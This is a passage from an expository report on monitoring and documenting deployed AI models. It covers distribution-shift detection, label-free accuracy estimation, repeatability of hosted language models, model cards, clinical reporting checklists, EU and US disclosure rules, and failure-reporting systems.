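*Validation is not enough* also tracks how many inputs are missing, how late they arrive and which features are available, none of which requires a statistical model of the inputs. A hospital can measure these automatically, and its software staff can often fix the cause of a sudden rise in missing or late inputs.

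### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

A monitor can correctly detect a change in a model's inputs that requires no action. Rabanser and colleagues tested a classifier on photographs of familiar objects taken from the opposite side. Their method detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The method also detected a harmless difference in how the sixes slanted between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the kidney trial, age and side had clearly shifted, but the file format caused most of the loss in performance.

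Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking whether a shift is harmful by training a classifier to separate old inputs from new ones, then labelling the inputs it most confidently classifies as new. If the deployed model is accurate on these, the shift is probably benign. In their experiments, this required labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the cases. The method can miss a harmful shift if the errors are mainly among new inputs that resemble the old ones.

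Concept shift is the opposite problem, and it is more dangerous because it triggers no alarm. Suppose a hospital sees 200 hazy chest X-rays a week, and its model labels all of them bacterial pneumonia. Of these labels, 160 are correct before a new virus arrives and 60 are correct afterwards. If the images look the same, a monitor of inputs or outputs will detect no change while the weekly errors rise from 40 to 140.

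Monitors that track errors would detect this, but they also have weaknesses. *What Changed?* (2026) compares several on simulated data and tries to adjust each to give no false alarms on stable data. Two methods gave false alarms at every setting tried. A third avoided them only at a setting that missed every real change in one of the simulations, and a fourth missed 60% of the changes in that simulation. All the adjusted error monitors also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed. Such an alarm may reflect a real rise in errors, because the new inputs can include more hard cases. But the usual response is to retrain the model on the assumption that the correct answers have changed, which would address the wrong cause.

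### Accuracy estimates from model confidence

An adopter would prefer an estimate of current accuracy to an alarm that something has changed. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence, so an average of 88% gives an estimated accuracy of 88%. This estimate is too high when a model is overconfident, as many are on unfamiliar data. Garg and colleagues proposed a correction called average thresholded confidence (ATC).

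1. Run the model on labelled cases from the original source, and record its error rate and its confidence in each answer.
2. Find the threshold that makes the share of cases with lower confidence equal to the error rate.
3. Run the model on new, unlabelled cases.
4. Use the share of new cases below the threshold as the estimated error rate.

For example, if the model makes 100 errors on 1,000 source cases, the threshold is the confidence value that 100 of those cases fall below, say 0.72. If 360 of 2,000 new cases fall below 0.72, the estimated error rate is 18%. The method only requires the share of cases below the threshold to match the error rate on the new data, even if the low-confidence cases aren't the ones the model got wrong.

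The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after Garg and colleagues adjusted the models' confidence on source data. In these tests, ATC measured confidence by how concentrated the predicted probabilities were.

| Data | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| New versions of ImageNet | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
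| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC estimated accuracy much better than average confidence did, but it was unreliable when the new data contained subtypes absent from the training data. An estimate that is off by 18 points on average can't support a decision to keep using a model. Garg and colleagues also constructed a case in which ATC overestimates accuracy because the most informative feature has a narrower range in the new data.

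Research from 2025 and 2026 has improved some performance estimates, but they still depend on assumptions about the shift. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares average confidence with a method that measures how far the model's outputs are from the mix of classes in the training labels. Most of the second method's errors were below 10 percentage points, and it was less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the model's predictions. Because it uses the training mix as its reference, it could mislead if the true mix changed.

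*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises earlier methods for relying entirely on the model under test, whose outputs become biased when the data shift. It adds evidence from a separate general-purpose model, which helps only if that model doesn't make the same mistakes. *Suitability Filter* (2025) has the more modest goal of testing whether accuracy has dropped, but it too has labels only from the original source.

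Even choosing an assumption can be difficult. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied one source of change at a time, and it considers population changes and faulty data together, both of which were present in the kidney trial. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) lists other common assumptions, such as that only a few features have shifted or that outcomes are about as frequent as before. An adopter can check such an assumption only by confirming some outcomes.

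### Waiting for confirmed outcomes

Confirmed outcomes can reveal any kind of shift, but they take time to arrive. Suppose a clinic randomly selects 20 cases a week to confirm, and each diagnosis takes four weeks. If accuracy drops suddenly from 90% to 85%, the clinic needs about 13 weeks to collect 250 cases and another four for the last diagnoses. By then it has used the less accurate model for about four months, and a test on those cases still has a one-in-five chance of missing the drop.

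A clinic that tests a model every week to catch problems sooner will also get more false alarms. Even if nothing has changed, a year of independent weekly tests at the 5% level has a 93% chance of producing at least one. To reduce this risk, the clinic can use a stricter threshold each week or a method designed for continuous testing, but both require stronger evidence to raise an early alarm.

The cases with known outcomes may also be unrepresentative. If doctors order a biopsy only when the model flags a patient, the clinic learns how many flagged patients had cancer but not how many cancers the model missed. Monitoring based on those biopsies could show a stable positive predictive value even if sensitivity fell sharply. To detect that fall, the clinic needs to follow up some of the patients the model did not flag.

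The number of alerts is available immediately but hard to interpret. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* notes that a widely used sepsis model raised more alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which probably disrupted care. The count alone couldn't show whether more patients had sepsis or the model had become less accurate.

### Outcomes that the model has changed

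When staff act on a model's correct predictions, they can make the model look less accurate in later monitoring. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of them would deteriorate without extra care. Another 18 would deteriorate among the 900 it does not flag. The model's positive predictive value is 40%, and its sensitivity is 40 out of 58, or 69%. If doctors act on the alerts and prevent half of the 40 from deteriorating, the records will show 20 flagged patients and 18 others who deteriorated. The measured predictive value falls to 20% and the sensitivity to 53%, although the model has not changed and its alerts have helped 20 patients.

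Retraining on these records could harm patients. The new model would learn that patients like those flagged deteriorate only half as often as they would without help, and it might stop flagging some of them. Those patients would then lose that help.

Acting on a prediction can also make a model look better than it is. For example, a sepsis alert can prompt clinicians to place the orders that count towards a sepsis diagnosis. The two effects can occur together, so stable accuracy after deployment is ambiguous.

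A silent trial avoids the problem only until the model goes live. After that, a hospital could withhold a small random share of alerts and compare outcomes. This is hard to justify if the alerts are known to save lives, but easier if their benefit is uncertain. *AI as an intervention* also recommends off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate what would have happened if doctors had made different decisions. The estimate will be biased if the records omit reasons for the doctors' decisions, such as signs of illness that they noticed but didn't write down.

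### Sending the same prompts to an endpoint

An adopter of a hosted language model can watch for changes by sending it the same prompts at regular intervals. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, show why raising an alarm whenever the answers differ does not work.

One research team had planned to use a language model to judge partly written solutions to arithmetic problems. Before starting, they set minimum standards for how repeatable its judgements had to be. In one check, the median correlation between the model's repeated rankings of four solutions had to be 0.90, but it was only 0.40. In about 84% of the tasks, the four solutions were either all correct or all incorrect, so there was often no real difference to rank.

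In another check, Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests to rank ten candidates, then repeated them a day later. The repeated requests were byte-for-byte identical, with the temperature at zero. They required 99 rankings to match, but only 78 did. Every request had succeeded, and the model name and all other recorded details were unchanged.

Zhu and Zhang tested whether an overnight update could explain the differences in output by repeating the 100 requests five times on each of two days. Median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days, so the extra day made no measurable difference. Median same-day agreement at four providers ranged from 74% to 88%. At one provider, a "fingerprint" identifying the software setup stayed constant, but agreement was still only about 88%.

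The disagreement looked much smaller by other measures. In the original 100 repeats, the judge ranked the same candidate first 95 times, and 98.6% of the pairwise comparisons came out the same way. An adopter who needs only the top choice should therefore monitor only that, and should decide this before seeing the results, because choosing a measure afterwards makes it easy to pick one that supports a preferred conclusion.

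Running the model on one's own hardware reduced the instability but did not eliminate it. With software designed to give the same result at any batch size, agreement was 98.7% on a quiet server and 89.3% when eight other streams of requests were running. This test covered one model on one setup, so it shows that heavy load can cause instability, but not that load explains the results at commercial providers.

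Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot of about 1,000 calls would have shown that neither threshold was reachable. That is roughly 2% of the 52,988 requests they attempted in the two original campaigns. The later pilot, which showed that the 99% requirement was unrealistic, cost three yuan, less than half a US dollar.

An adopter can run the same kind of pilot before setting an alarm. In the two-day experiment, agreement between same-day runs varied from 73% to 83%, so an alarm set to go off below 99% would have gone off every time. In a second experiment, one of the five days was noticeably less stable for no visible reason, so the pilot should last several days. Combining repeated answers reduces the noise. In a simulation based on the measured disagreements, two rankings that each combined five separate rankings agreed 98% of the time.

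The results come from a ranking task, where tiny differences can visibly change the output. Tasks with simpler answers would probably show more agreement. But even a well-designed alarm can miss a small fault, such as the routing error that at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

A changed answer is not necessarily worse. *Ventor-QTest* finds no significant relation between how unusual a route's outputs looked and its accuracy on GPQA Diamond (correlation 0.35, p = 0.45), though its seven routes are too few to rule out a moderate relation. If the fixed set of questions includes some with known answers, the adopter can measure accuracy as well as change.

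### Mandatory local tests and shared ones

*Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) calls the shortage of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety a major gap in medical AI. According to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, McCradden leads Project CANAIRI, which is writing guidance for silent trials, and would like these trials to become a mandatory part of adoption. The kidney model supports making them mandatory, because it had passed its developers' test and no further testing on the original JPEG files would have exposed the fault.

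A mandate would need a clear standard to be useful. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for running them, so a hospital could comply by running a trial too small to detect problems. Monitoring also lacks a clear standard. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that US and European regulators encourage monitoring without specifying methods, and that many health systems lack the equipment and expertise to do it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire models in practice.

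Labelling test cases is a greater burden for small adopters. At ten minutes a case, a specialist needs about 42 hours to label 250 cases. A large hospital can spread this work over thousands of patients, while a small clinic has to do the same amount for a few hundred. Some tests are impractical for small clinics, since one that sees ten cancers a year would need 25 years to collect 250.

Shared testing would reduce the burden. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* examines a proposal for a monitoring service shared by many hospitals. In a federated service, patient data generally stay at each site, and the sites share only summaries. The study is a computer simulation, so it can't show whether hospitals would join, pay or act on the results.

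Pooling results can also hide a fault at a single clinic. Suppose 25 clinics with ten cancers each share their results. The model catches 90% of cancers at 24 of the clinics but only 40% at the last, where the images are in the wrong format. The pooled sensitivity is 88%, which looks fine, but the last clinic's ten cases are enough to reveal the fault. A model that catches 90% of cancers would catch four or fewer out of ten less than once in 5,000 tries. Small adopters could therefore use a few local cases to look for gross faults and rely on a shared service to detect small differences.

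## Evidence on documentation and failure reports

A small clinic that can label only a few local cases has to decide where to look for a model's faults. The developer and earlier adopters may already know where the model fails and can share this through documentation and failure reports. Most research on these documents counts what they contain, and much less of it measures whether reading them helps adopters avoid failures.

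### What an adopter needs to be told

| Information | Failure it can reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the test data and definition of the outcome | Poor results with different patients, equipment or labels | Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria |
| Results by subgroup | A weakness hidden by the average, or a group nobody tested | A model with a 7.5% overall error rate can misread 30% of bedside X-rays |
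| Software versions and settings | An installation failure | Ollama's default repetition penalty lowered a DeepSeek model's mathematics score |
| Known failures | Errors that standard tests rarely include | Whisper can invent text when nobody is speaking |
| Changes since release | Local tests that no longer apply to the current files | Moonshot changed Kimi K2's chat template after release |

Information about a model's failures has to be specific enough to act on. A warning that a model "may be less accurate for some images" doesn't identify which images a hospital should test. If the developer reports that accuracy drops from 90% to 70% on images from portable machines, the hospital knows to label some of its own images from those machines first.

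People who reuse pretrained models often find the documentation incomplete. Ten of the 12 experienced Hugging Face users whom Jiang and colleagues interviewed complained of missing information. Many research papers also don't name the inference engine used to produce their results.

### What model cards contain

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) to describe a model's version, intended uses, training and test data, and performance. They also asked for separate results for relevant groups and combinations of groups, such as older women. Hugging Face later adopted the format, but its sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional.

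*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a model card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program searched the cards for keywords that indicate each standard section.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
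| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even among the most popular models, fewer than half of the cards had an Evaluation section. Evaluation sections tended to give one overall figure instead of results by subgroup. A second program, which sorted sentences by subject, found performance results in 26.9% of the Evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. It may have missed results in tables.

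A Limitations section may also contain little that an adopter can use. In the top 100, 89% of these sections included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not intended for production. About half discussed limits of the training data. This information is more useful because an adopter can compare it with local data.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found model cards for 498 of them, and 376 of the cards had fields specifically about safety. But the safety sections often contained only a warning that a model "may generate harmful content", with no description of the tests or the failures the developers had seen.

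Chae and colleagues also found that developers rarely disclose in a standard way whether they trained a model on another model's outputs. This matters because a model trained this way can inherit the other model's faults, as models trained on Whisper's transcripts might.

Within these 500 models, the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety and governance keywords a card contained. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using more of these terms than Alibaba did for its Qwen models. Liang and colleagues found fuller cards among the most popular models, but they compared the top 100 with a far wider range, including models hardly anyone used. An adopter choosing between two popular models therefore can't assume that the more popular one has the better card.

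The largest recent count, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), also covers less popular models. It used a program to extract information about 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The program found training or related datasets listed for 39% of the models, technical limitations for 17% and a safety risk assessment for 10%. It found technical limitations listed for 49% of models that had both a listed dataset and a linked research paper, compared with 7% of models that had neither.

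The program may have missed some information that the cards contain. It found no intended use or performance metric for any of the 97,940 models, although MedGemma's card, for example, has both. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports performance metrics in over 90% of the 100 Hugging Face cards it examined. The program probably doesn't recognise these items when they appear in ordinary text, so its low counts are better evidence of what software can find automatically than of what a careful reader could learn.

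Training data are often poorly documented too. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites an analysis of Hugging Face dataset cards that found documentation for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets but only 7.9% of those with no downloads.

### Large companies' disclosures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major developers of general-purpose models from 0 to 100 on what they disclose. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages are based on different sets of companies and indicators.

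Companies tended to publish test results for capabilities and risks, but were less open about their methods, whether outsiders could reproduce the results, and how much the training data overlapped with the test data. Adopters need to know the overlap to judge whether contamination may have inflated a score.

### Whether better cards help

Liang and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on the effect of model cards. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The researchers compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new card was added. They made the same comparison for 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

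In the batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%), with no significant change in the comparison group. In the batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. Together, the two batches are weak evidence that cards increase downloads.

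Downloads also don't measure what matters most to adopters, which is how well a model works on their data. A good card should lead some people not to use a model. A children's hospital may choose another model after reading that nobody has tested this one on children, and the card will have helped by reducing downloads. A better experiment would give some adopters a detailed card and others a sparse one, then compare which models they choose and how those models perform on their data.

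Developers may object to the time it takes to write a card, which averaged 40 minutes in the experiment. At that rate, writing cards for the 42,859 models that lacked one in 2022 would have taken about 28,600 hours, though any one developer would usually have had little to do. The 40 minutes covered only the writing. Testing a model on several subgroups takes far longer, especially if specialists have to label the cases.

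*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) explores having a language model write model cards. This could save writing time, but a language model can't supply results of tests that nobody ran, and someone who knows the model being documented would have to check the text for invented details.

### TRIPOD+AI and clinical prediction models

Researchers who publish a clinical prediction model can follow a more detailed standard called TRIPOD, a checklist for reporting how they developed and tested the model. Its 2024 update, TRIPOD+AI, covers machine learning as well as conventional statistics. *Survival Prediction in Patients With Bladder Cancer Undergoing Radical Cystectomy*, which follows the checklist, describes the checklist's purpose as giving other researchers enough detail to appraise and replicate a study.

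Many papers leave out details that an adopter would need. *Mortality Risk Prediction Models for People With Kidney Failure* reviews 50 studies. None explained its sample size, 26 didn't report whether data were missing or how they handled missing data, and 28 didn't fully specify the model. Suppose a developer replaced missing blood results with the average but didn't report it, and an adopter's software replaces them with zero. The same patient would get a different risk score, and the adopter couldn't find the mismatch by reading the paper.

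*Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* found better reporting in 30 studies of oesophageal cancer. The typical study met 65% of the criteria, but only seven studies provided their code and only five considered fairness. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* reports average adherence of 60% across 28 studies of cancer patients. All 28 described their participants and outcomes, but only four reported on updating the model.

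The figures for COVID-19 were much lower. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* gives average adherence of 28% for 22 machine learning studies and 38% for 31 conventional ones. The comparison is somewhat weaker than the title suggests, because the reviewers scored the machine learning studies on TRIPOD+AI and the others on the original TRIPOD. Researchers who published before 2024 could not have followed TRIPOD+AI, although the original checklist had existed since 2015.

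High adherence doesn't mean that a model works, since researchers could score 100% by reporting every detail of a badly designed model. The checklist helps readers see the bad design, such as testing on a random split of one hospital's data.

### The duty to inform adopters in the EU

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to document them. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Under Article 53, the provider must give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand what it can and can't do. Annex XII sets the minimum content, including the relevant software versions, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data.

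This would help an adopter find some installation failures and distribution shifts. However, the annex doesn't specifically ask for subgroup results or a list of known failures, so a provider has some freedom in how it explains the model's limits.

The Act also exempts open models from this duty if they have a free and open-source licence and their weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. Chae and colleagues found permissive open-source licences on 61.4% of the 500 popular models, so many of them could qualify. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". *Studying AI Act Mentions* explains that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations or if the EU's AI Office designates it. Most small models that a clinic or laboratory could run on its own computers are far below that threshold.

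The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover more of the information an adopter needs. Article 13 requires instructions that give the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce it and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

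Some developers worry that detailed documentation would expose trade secrets, and Article 53 protects confidential business information. This is a good reason to withhold some training methods or data, but a weaker one for withholding accuracy by age group or the definition of sepsis, since a competitor could not rebuild a model from these. Results for individual patients are more sensitive because of privacy, but a developer can usually publish totals for each subgroup instead.

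### The US rule on clinical prediction tools

A US rule known as HTI-1 requires disclosure about hospital prediction models, but it is about to end. It applies to certified health software, which more than 96% of US hospitals use, according to National Law Review. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that software companies don't have to offer prediction tools, but those that do must tell users how the tools work and perform.

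The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports 31 required items, called source attributes. They include the intended use, uses the developer considers out of scope, and descriptions of the training and test data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The California Attorney General compared these disclosures to a nutrition label in a 2026 letter on the plan to remove them.

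The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, has now removed the requirement in a new rule, HTI-5. The rule's official text, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), says it aims to reduce the burden on software developers. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the rule drops 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) explains that developers will also no longer have to manage the risks of their prediction tools to be certified.

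The change takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to the US Government Accountability Office's review *Department of Health and Human Services*. The disclosure duty was therefore still in force in early December 2026.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the arguments. ONC found that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care. It also argued that compliance discouraged investment and that other federal rules already deal with the safety of algorithms. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the cards' main readers are the hospital staff who buy, approve and monitor software.

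The reply is persuasive but incomplete. A committee deciding whether to install a sepsis model needs a description of the test data, while a doctor treating a patient has little use for one. How often clinicians open the cards is therefore poor evidence of the cards' value to committees. But supporters of the rule also need evidence that committees used the cards to reject unsuitable models or plan better tests. The rise in local testing between the 2023 and 2024 hospital surveys isn't such evidence, because the disclosure duty only began in January 2025.

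The cost of the model cards is also unclear. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule.

Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. This will probably be easier for a large health system than for a small rural hospital, which has less bargaining power and may have nobody who knows what to ask for.

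### How failures reach developers

A developer can document a failure only after learning of it. Adopters often report problems on a project's issue tracker. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found that complaints there about a model's performance and output quality took the longest to close. Reporting can be difficult when several organisations share the fault. Fixing Kimi K2's missing tool calls required changes to both Moonshot's model files and vLLM, so a report to only Moonshot or only vLLM's developers might have led to a partial repair.

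Known cases suggest that delays vary widely, from seven weeks for MedGemma's missing image marker to about 14 months for Whisper's invented text. OpenAI improved Whisper in its hosted service, so people who had already downloaded the weights would have kept the old version. These delays cover only failures that someone eventually found.

A public finding may also take years to change what other adopters do. More than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model in 2025, four years after the unfavourable Michigan re-test. Some may have found it adequate in local tests, but others may never have seen the research.

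### Incident databases and official reports

Incident databases collect failures from many organisations. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, relies heavily on news coverage, so it is more likely to include a chatbot's harmful advice to a teenager than an error in one laboratory's image format, even if the format error affects more adopters. A news story may also leave out the model version and settings that other adopters need to check for the same fault.

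Regulators can require reports, but their rules cover only some failures. US rules generally give medical device manufacturers 30 days to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused. Nonalgorithmic points out that many prediction tools in health records fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's device review. Even with a regulated tool, someone has to connect the harm to the model. If a sepsis model fails to flag a patient who later dies, the hospital may record a death from sepsis and never consider the missing alert.

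In the EU, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office. For high-risk systems, the AI Act generally gives providers 15 days to report a serious incident, and less time for deaths and widespread harm. These limits start when the provider learns of the incident, so they don't shorten the time before anyone notices it.

Reports to an authority don't automatically reach other adopters. "Nonalgorithmic" describes a Medicare pilot in six US states, in which AI systems from six companies help decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In the pilot's first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the companies over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The agency did not announce the demands, and the public learned of them through a lawsuit by the Electronic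 Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

The records also show that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved 22 of every 38, which raised the share approved to 84%. Their approvals don't necessarily mean the AI made errors, since a cautious system may be meant to send doubtful cases to a person. Another organisation considering the same system would want these figures to plan how many reviewers it needs.

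### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Software companies have long had a procedure in which a researcher reports a security fault privately and the company has time to fix it before publication. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a similar system for general-purpose AI.

1. Researchers would report flaws in a standard form that identifies the affected system and its version.
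2. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws, not just security faults, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules.
3. A shared centre would pass each report to everyone it might affect, including other developers and the companies that build on their models.

The third step is the most useful for adopters of pretrained models, because a fault in a popular model can affect thousands of products, and the person who finds it in one can't know who makes the others. The first step would also help, because adopters could use the version number to check whether the report applies to their copy.

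Longpre and colleagues' paper makes a proposal without testing it, so it doesn't show how much faster adopters would learn of a flaw. Adopters of open models are especially hard to notify because the developer usually has no list of people who downloaded the weights. A model hub could help by showing a warning on the model's page and sending it to users who have asked for updates.

### Reports without denominators

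Even a well-run reporting system can't show how often a model fails, because it usually doesn't record how often people use the model. Suppose one model has 50 reported failures in a million uses and another has five in 10,000. The first has ten times as many reports, but the second has ten times the rate of reported failures (500 per million uses compared with 50). The first model could still fail more often per use if its users report a much smaller share of its failures.

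Counting failure reports is a poor way to choose a model. A popular model with an active issue tracker may have more reports because more people use it and its developer makes reporting easy. Publishing the number of uses alongside the reports would make models easier to compare, but it would not correct for failures that users don't notice.

A single report can still be useful if it is detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the failure. After reading that Whisper invents text during silence, a hospital can run 100 silent recordings through its own installation in an afternoon. The recordings don't need labels because any words in the transcripts must be wrong. The hospital can then combine the failure rate for its own version and settings with the share of silence in its real recordings to decide whether it needs a filter.
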